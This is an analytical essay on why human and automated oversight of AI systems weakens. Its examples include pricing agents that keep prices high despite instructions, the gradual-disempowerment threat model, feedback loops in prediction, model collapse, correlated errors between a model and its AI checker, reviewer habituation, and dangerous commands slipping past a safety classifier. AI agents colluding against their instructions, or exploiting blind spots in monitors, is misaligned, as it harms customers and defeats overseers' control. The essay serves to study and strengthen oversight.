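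They also found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports the opposite for a simulated market in which firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge. It covers 90 runs for each of three conditions. With no rules, about half the runs reached the most severe level of collusion. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions made only small and inconsistent differences, and with GPT-5-mini the average level of collusion was higher than with no rules.

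An outside system of warnings, fines and suspensions worked much better in that study, with about half the runs staying at the lowest level. Agents in 81 of the 90 runs still received at least one penalty, so they had not simply learned to follow the rules. The two studies differ in their markets and probably in the wording of their instructions, so their results don't show that telling agents not to collude always fails. But a retailer can't rely on an instruction that works in one market and fails in another.

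Approvers also cannot rely on reading an agent's explanations. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and found that neither honest nor misleading reasoning reliably accompanied collusive pricing.

There is less evidence from real markets. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs affected one another. But stations choose whether to buy the software, so researchers have to separate its effect from whatever led stations to adopt it. Language-model pricing is too recent for public data on a comparable scale.

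The word "collusion" is open to dispute. Prices might stay high because programs punish undercutting, or because they don't try low prices often enough to learn that they are profitable. Keppo and colleagues review other research which found that even minor changes to how a learning program explores its options can alter the outcome. They don't claim to know why their own agents raised prices, and they argue that high prices harm customers whatever the reason. That is true, but someone who wants to lower the prices still has to know which explanation is right, because more exploration would help only if the programs had tried low prices too rarely.

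### When competition removes the reviewer

A slower cascade can remove almost all human review. Suppose the retailer pays people £20 an hour to check every price change, which takes 20 hours of work a day. This costs £400 a day, or £5 per sale if it makes 80 sales a day. A rival that drops these checks can charge £5 less and change its prices sooner. The retailer's manager might respond by checking only the largest changes, which is sensible for one firm. If rivals then cut their checks further, the manager faces the same choice again. The industry could end up with almost no human review even if every firm would have preferred to keep some.

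Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to happen across the whole economy. They argue that firms with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage against firms that hand over control to AI, and may become uncompetitive. AI systems can work without rest, and firms can copy them quickly. Firms also face fewer rules and taxes when they use AI than when they employ people. And if firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

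Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Human labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, consumers can buy elsewhere, and governments depend on taxes from people's work. If AI replaces most human labour, these sources of influence weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity and even lead to extinction, without any AI system seeking power. They add that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

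The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets out several objections. The first is that people would still own capital. Even if wages disappeared, the income from machines would go to their owners, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the danger is a few people becoming extremely powerful rather than everyone losing power.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through capital or redistribution, but expect them to have less and less say in economic decisions. On Wiblin's podcast, co-author David Duvenaud compares such owners to the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats lost out to other people, so it doesn't explain how machines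 would come to own the wealth.

The essay also objects that the most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. Its author guesses that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power despite well-aligned AI as it is to suffer extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If AI is well aligned, handing decisions to it may even be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. A commenter in the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* similarly suggests that corrigible AI, which acts as an extension of its user, would address the problem fairly directly. Another points out that the paper's authors disagree.

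*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, restates the reason for this disagreement, which is that we should expect economies and states to serve people less well when human thinking is no longer useful to them. The retailer's cascade supports part of this on a small scale, since all three agents pursued exactly the objectives the business gave them and it still lost money. But this falls far short of showing that faithful agents would disempower humanity, and a retailer that noticed the loss could change the objectives.

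The essay's author also objects that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But the executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies which profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so the response may weaken as the need for it grows. The essay's author doubts that competition would stop the leaders of a few dominant countries and AI companies from protecting their own interests, because so few people would have to agree. That may be right, but thousands of retailers would find it much harder to agree to keep their price reviewers.

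Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about strict oversight with economic reasoning and give no measurements of firms that kept or dropped it. Competition doesn't discourage every kind of review. If checking price changes prevents mistakes that would cost the retailer more than £400 a day, a rival that drops its checks is at a disadvantage. The pressure to drop reviews is strongest when they mainly protect other people or prevent rare losses far in the future. A check on whether two retailers' agents are keeping lamp prices high mainly protects other people, because the retailer would pay for it and its customers would benefit.

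## How decisions change the information that overseers rely on

Even if a retailer keeps all its reviewers, they rely on records that its own agents help to produce. Suppose customers want 80 chairs a day, but after a slow week the purchasing agent forecasts daily sales of 60 and orders 60. The retailer sells all 60, so sales match the forecast and the agent orders 60 again. The approver sees a perfect forecast and no surplus stock. The sales record doesn't include the 20 customers a day who left because the chair was out of stock.

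In this feedback loop, a decision changes the world, or what people record about it, and the record informs the next decision. The overseer judges the system by the same record. When the retailer's agents drove up discounts and stock, an approver could at least have seen the numbers rise. Here the numbers stay steady and consistent with one another while the retailer loses a quarter of its customers.

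### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In their simplified example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

To put invented numbers on this, let *θ* be the default rate, in per cent, that the bank predicts for a group of borrowers. Suppose the rate it then observes is:

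*observed rate* = 10 + *e*·*θ*

The number *e* measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Each year the bank retrains its model by replacing the prediction with the latest observed rate.

| Retraining | Prediction when *e* = 0.5 | Prediction when *e* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |

At *e* = 0.5 the predictions settle at 20, because a prediction of 20 produces an observed rate of 10 + 10 = 20. At *e* = 1.1 each step is 10% larger than the one before, so the predictions diverge. At a real bank, the predictions would stop rising only when every borrower defaulted.

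Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. They measure a model's errors with a loss function, and the effect of its predictions on the data with a sensitivity ε, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the loss function and β limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. For squared error γ equals β, so the limit on ε is one, as it is for the bank. Like the small-gain theorem, the condition requires a disturbance to shrink each time it goes around the feedback loop.

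Retraining may also never settle if people respond abruptly to predictions. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers who avoid every road where an app predicts a jam could cause a similar pattern.

### Why a settled prediction can be a bad one

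The bank's prediction of 20% is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best prediction for the data that result from using it. If the bank instead set its interest rates as though everyone would repay, only 10% would default. Half the defaults therefore result from the bank's response to its predictions. The approver can't discover this from a dashboard that compares predictions with outcomes, because the dashboard would show no error.

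A stable prediction doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose odds shift towards the prediction. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and this rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for every point added to the prediction. The stable prediction, which matches the odds it produces, is about 64%. A prediction of 75% gives a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, because the coin has become less random. An organisation that rewards a model only for small errors may therefore reward it for making people more predictable.

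Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one when predictions have a weak effect and the loss function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable prediction can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and another in which methods that search for stability converge on the prediction with the largest expected error. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a stable model always appears optimal on its own data. An overseer who looks only at those data therefore has no reason to replace it.

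A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) starts with a recommender whose model of its users is unbiased. Recommending an item makes a positive response 20% more likely, and withholding it makes one 20% less likely. After about 10,000 steps, the retrained model predicts responses well, but its estimates of users' underlying preferences are about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The platform records only users' real responses, not their underlying preferences.

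### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police who send patrols where they have found crime before will find more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with two regions, one officer and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in region A and a black ball for each one in region B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching region and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

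When both regions have the same crime rate, the urn's contents never come to reflect this. The share of patrols sent to each region settles at a random value, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

When the rates differ, one region eventually receives almost every patrol. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in region A and 11% in region B, B's share approaches 100%, although a fair split would give it about 52%. The drift is very slow at these rates. Ignoring chance, the number of records in A grows as the number in B raised to the power 10/11. If each region starts with one record, A still has about 285,000 when B has a million, and a real city would have changed long before then.

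Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. These estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the region with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the region with the second most. The model sent all patrols to the first region. Reports from residents reduce the error because they come from both regions wherever the officer goes. If these reports and the crimes found on patrol count equally, the paper's formula gives the first region about 60% of patrols.

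One proposed correction for uneven patrolling changes the prediction software's input and leaves the software alone. If police patrol region A on 90% of days and region B on 10%, they discard a random 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If the two regions have equal crime and patrols find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, nine remain from each. The police could instead keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often they patrol its region, a method that survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. In simulations of the commercial program PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones varied around the right proportions.

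The correction works only if police patrol both regions, because a region they never visit produces no records to keep or weight. It also depends on patrols discovering crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues concede that crime reports are often skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution may then fail. For example, if officers search people more thoroughly in A, discarding records does not remove the resulting surplus of incidents from A. Their evidence comes from models and simulations, so it shows how the loop works but not how far patrols have drifted in any real city.

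### Models trained on generated text

A language model's output can become training data for its successors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on text generated by the previous generation, and called the resulting decline *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 concerns a rare subject, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of containing no sentences about it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the subject. In the later stages, the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

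They tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. They also trained those models for twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original data.

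Later results on how much real data a model needs seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simplified setting when generated data replace real data completely, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% *generated* data can stop a model from improving. These results differ partly because researchers define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, a much stricter test than whether it declines without limit.

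Training on 1% real data can prevent endless decline but still leave a poor model. Suppose each generation of a model estimates one quantity and adds a fresh, independent sampling error. If a share *r* of the training data is real and the rest reproduces the previous estimate, each generation also carries over (1 − *r*) times the old error. With no real data, the variance of the error grows without limit. With 10% real data, it levels off at about five times the variance of a single fresh error, and with 1%, at about 50 times.

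Developers can also keep the real data and add generated data to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes several studies in which this reduced the decline, and one that proved a model remains stable only if the share of real data is high enough. Whichever method developers use, they need original data for testing as well as training. Shumailov and colleagues could measure the decline because they tested every generation on the original text. A developer who tested each model only on its predecessor's output would not learn which subjects had disappeared.

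### People and AI systems that bias each other

Working with a biased system can change human judgement, which is an obvious source of independent evidence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose that answer 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

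Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help, answering each time before they saw its answer. The share of "more sad" responses among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. It averaged 56.3% during the interaction, compared with 49.9% beforehand. Relative to the spread between people, this difference was large by the usual conventions (*d* = 0.84).

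The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. It classified every set as "more sad" when they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, because always choosing the more common answer is the most accurate strategy when nothing else predicts the answer.

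People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become significantly more biased. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the network. Part of the difference came from how the answers were labelled, since people absorbed less of the network's bias when they thought its answers came from a person.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average, they overestimated by 2.7 points themselves, up from 0.6 (*d* = 0.28). An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5 (*d* = 0.32). The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers from the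 image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%, while a control group showed no increase.

None of these experiments tested the whole loop by training a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is an inference from its separate steps. The experiments also don't show how long the bias lasts.

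Several later studies support the individual steps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 616 people classified tissue samples for an invented disease. A simulated AI was always wrong about one kind of borderline sample. In the second experiment, after the researchers switched the AI off, participants still misclassified 24% to 31% of those samples, depending on the version of the task. A warning that AI can be biased reduced this to 13% or 14%. About 82% of the people who received no warning said they had noticed errors, so noticing the errors was not enough to protect them. In the third experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

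Biased advice has similar effects on judgements about other people. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits for strangers from their faces. Stereotyped AI recommendations made their choices more stereotyped than before, and the second experiment replicated key findings from the first. In a hiring experiment, participants selected three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Their choices mirrored the racial bias of the simulated AI advice (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). On bias in the models themselves, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that language models were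 more biased than people when judging competence from faces.

The influence can also be good. Allan and colleagues found that recommendations which contradicted stereotypes could reverse participants' bias, although this effect spread less well. People may also help stabilize a group of AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research on networks that revised stories, which found that AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

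### Missing outcomes and shared errors

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers see the performance only of people they hire, and that courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if those prisoners are released. Suppose a bank rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 it accepts default. The bank's dashboard shows that 95% of borrowers repaid, and it would show the same figure whether 20 or 160 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* describes a similar loop in health care, where a system's output affects who receives services and the service records are then used to train its next version.

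Organisations often use a second AI model to check the first. But when the two agree, nobody receives an alert, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that people can't tell from agreement alone whether the models are both right or have made the same mistake. Suppose a model and its checker each misjudge 100 of 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, the checker misses about ten of the first model's mistakes. If the checker also misjudges half of the claims that the first model gets wrong, it misses 50. The checker is 90% accurate in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

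Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using another type of checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge erred in the same places, and still did with each vendor's more advanced models.

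In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces error variance by only about 15%, whereas averaging three independent ones reduces it by two thirds. But the 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' shared bias. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors whatever they know. A comparison with people on the same questions would be more informative.

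Spiro also looked for signs that the models influenced human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, and found none beyond what the facts explained. But the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

### Independent measurements and random checks

An overseer can escape the loop by collecting some evidence that doesn't depend on the system's decisions. The retailer could order 100 chairs on a few randomly chosen days. If it sold 80 on those days, the approver would learn that the forecast of 60 was too low, though the retailer would have to store the unsold chairs. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose a region at random each day would also learn the true crime rates.

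The bank could accept a random 20 of the 200 applicants it would otherwise reject. If two of them defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 10% for the whole group, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The choice has to be random, because if a loan officer picked the 20 who seemed most promising, the bank would learn little about the other 180. Such experiments are acceptable when a mistake costs a bank some money, but a court could not release prisoners it considers dangerous at random to test its predictions.

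Accepting a few applicants the bank would otherwise reject would reveal missing outcomes but not the harm done by high interest rates. To measure that harm, the bank would have to vary the rates, which it could do by choosing some borrowers at random and charging them as though it expected no defaults. In the example with *e* = 0.5, 10% of this group would default, compared with 20% of the others, and the approver would see how much the higher rates charged because of the prediction add to defaults.

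Overseers need a different kind of evidence, rather than just another opinion, to detect shared errors. For example, a count of chairs in the warehouse can contradict two models that agree on the stock level. Overseers also need to know when several reports come from one source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulated people who passed on AI reports without adding evidence. Training models to account for where reports came from reduced three measures of error by an average of 65% to 77% for one model family and 79% to 91% for another.

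Human checks also need to be independent of the system. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, but they still absorbed its bias from earlier trials. It would be safer to give a random sample of cases to people who do not normally work with the system, and to include some cases whose answers the organisation already knows. This would also help to show whether errors come from acquired bias or from the loss of skill that can follow long reliance on AI.

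Random checks are slow to find rare harms, such as the few bad price changes the retailer's monitor missed. They also have to measure the right thing, because accurate figures for each agent separately would not have shown the loss on garden chairs.

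## How people's ability to oversee declines with use

Random checks help only if the people making them still pay attention and know how to do the work. Long use of a reliable system can weaken both attention and skill. People watch less closely when a system is usually right, and their skills fade when it does the work they used to practise on. Approval can become a habit, and managers who see few problems may cut the staff and time that review needs. These processes often occur together but have different causes, so a rest might restore an approver's attention without bringing back a lost skill.

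### From control rooms to coding agents

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described most of these problems in factories and cockpits. Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. Bainbridge considered this an impossible task. The machine makes decisions faster than anyone can follow, and if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to assess them.

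Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also observed that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing above and below it, much as the retailer's overseer did with hour-old stock reports. An operator who has only monitored for years may have become inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

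Later research found that complacency arises with systems that are highly reliable but imperfect, since people watch unreliable systems closely and perfect systems make no errors to miss. It affects experts as well as novices, and tends to be worse when they have other tasks to do. A related tendency, automation bias, leads people to follow a system even when their own senses contradict it. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% when pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

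Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents make this old problem worse. An agent's user is often also its overseer, and has to pursue their own goal while judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them. Users in this position approve requests quickly, think less about the work, and become less able to judge the next request.

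Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers accept confident, easily skimmed summaries, training can make the next version produce more of them. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of their evidence consists of developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which measures how many of an agent's errors people catch.

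### A better agent with more uncaught errors

Suppose 4% of the pricing agent's decisions are wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors. An upgrade halves the error rate to 2%, but the reviewer pays less attention because they see fewer mistakes, and catches only 50%.

| In every 10,000 decisions | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 400 | 200 |
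| Errors the reviewer catches | 320 | 100 |
| Errors that reach customers | 80 (0.8%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Decisions reviewed per error caught | 31 | 100 |

The agent makes half as many errors, but 25% more errors reach customers. These numbers are invented, and the retailer would have been better off if the reviewer's attention had declined less, so that they still caught more than 60% of the errors. The reviewer is still useful, because without one all 200 errors would reach customers.

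Such losses add up in a network. If every sale depends on a price, an order and a delivery, each with the same rate of uncaught errors, and the errors are independent, the share of sales with at least one uncaught error rises from about 2.4% to 3.0%.

The retailer's records would not show the decline, because they contain only the errors that the reviewer caught. Those fell from 3.2% of decisions to 1.0%, so the agent appears to be more than three times as reliable when it is only twice as reliable. This matters for policies that reduce oversight as agents prove reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability. That is sensible, but the measure of reliability has to count errors that the usual reviewers missed.

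### How approval becomes routine

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

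Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The paper adds that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the shift may come from users changing the product to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average without anyone's habits changing. The interruptions are encouraging, but they don't show how many errors users caught, since people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds.

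Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides stronger evidence of inattention. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone proves little because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

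The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who got the command late may have differed in other ways from those who got it early. But testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may already have had a habit of letting commands through, or they may have cared less because they weren't working on their own projects but in a test environment.

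Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the new default in its product. In this mode, a second AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was also more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different tasks.

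The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he wants independent confirmation that auto mode can resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to deny agents access to data and tools that could cause harm.

Two studies of human reviewers who check AI agents' code found a similar trend over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments, and the two changes tended to go together (a correlation of −0.556). The paper considers whether reviewers had learned to trust good code, were working through a backlog or had stopped looking carefully. It favours the last, arguing that reviewers who trusted the code would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, because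 even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code improves.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approvals rose steadily, but did not find the expected deterioration in the language of reviewers' comments. So the change in behaviour seems real, but its cause is uncertain. A direct test would need code with known faults, so that researchers could count how many the reviewers missed.

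If every request uses up some attention, asking a person more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, but does not test it on people. Suppose the retailer's pricing agent makes 600 price changes a day, six of them bad, and the 60 riskiest include five of those six. An approver who sees only those 60 and catches 80% of the errors catches four bad changes. If the agent sends all 600 and the approver's detection rate falls to 50%, the approver catches only three.

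### What happens to skill

The best evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

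Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The detection rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly reflect a return to their usual level after an unusually good period. The researchers had no data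 on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% before to 27.2% after. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23%.

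The trials also differed in whether doctors were still using AI when researchers measured their unassisted work. The Polish doctors still used it for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore wear off once people stop using AI. That would help overseers less than doctors, because overseers may have to take over from an AI system they were using earlier the same day.

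Other studies are more reassuring. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) defends a long-term observational study in which detection held up without evidence of deskilling, but the doctors in that study worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. Sánchez's review of the medical evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning it generates a hypothesis but does not demonstrate an effect.

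None of these colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes smaller experiments that came closer to testing this, in which people's accuracy in reading medical images fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer.

### When organisations stop paying for review

A manager can weaken oversight by cutting reviewers' hours, even if every reviewer stays alert. At the retailer, a two-minute check costs about 67p. In the example above, each error caught cost about £21 before the upgrade and £67 after it. That increase would make cutting hours look like a sensible saving, even without pressure from competitors who have already cut theirs.

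*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a similar effect on incentives. As automated checking improves, the return on human checking skill falls, so workers have less reason to acquire it and employers have less reason to pay for it. In the World Economic Forum article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The retailer has the same problem when its pricing approver retires and the successor has never set a price without the agent.

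Claude Code's auto mode could create this problem too. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Much like Bainbridge's operators, the user then has to judge the cases that have already caused trouble, after a long time without practice.

Cutting review time does not always do harm. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two people read each scan. With AI support, the reading workload fell by 44% and readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

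The trial is strong evidence because the researchers also counted cancers that the screening missed. A company that cuts its reviewers usually has no count of the errors it misses. The trial doesn't show whether the remaining readers will still be as good after ten years of working with AI, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Training, practice and planted errors

Telling people about the problem has had mixed results. In Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue samples, a warning roughly halved the errors people carried over from a biased AI. But Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. Training people to be sceptical could also make them reject good advice. In another trial Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model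 alone scored 92%.

Regular practice addresses skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend rotating people between work with and without AI. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because its doctors already had something like this rotation. They performed nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, but their detection rate was still lower than before. Perhaps practice helps less when people know they will soon have the AI again. Nobody has tested that explanation in these clinics, and a randomised comparison of different amounts of unaided practice would be more informative.

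An organisation can measure attention by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Suppose the retailer slips two bad price lists a week into the approver's queue. If the approver catches 10 of the 20 planted in ten weeks, the true detection rate is plausibly between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the rate has fallen below 80%.

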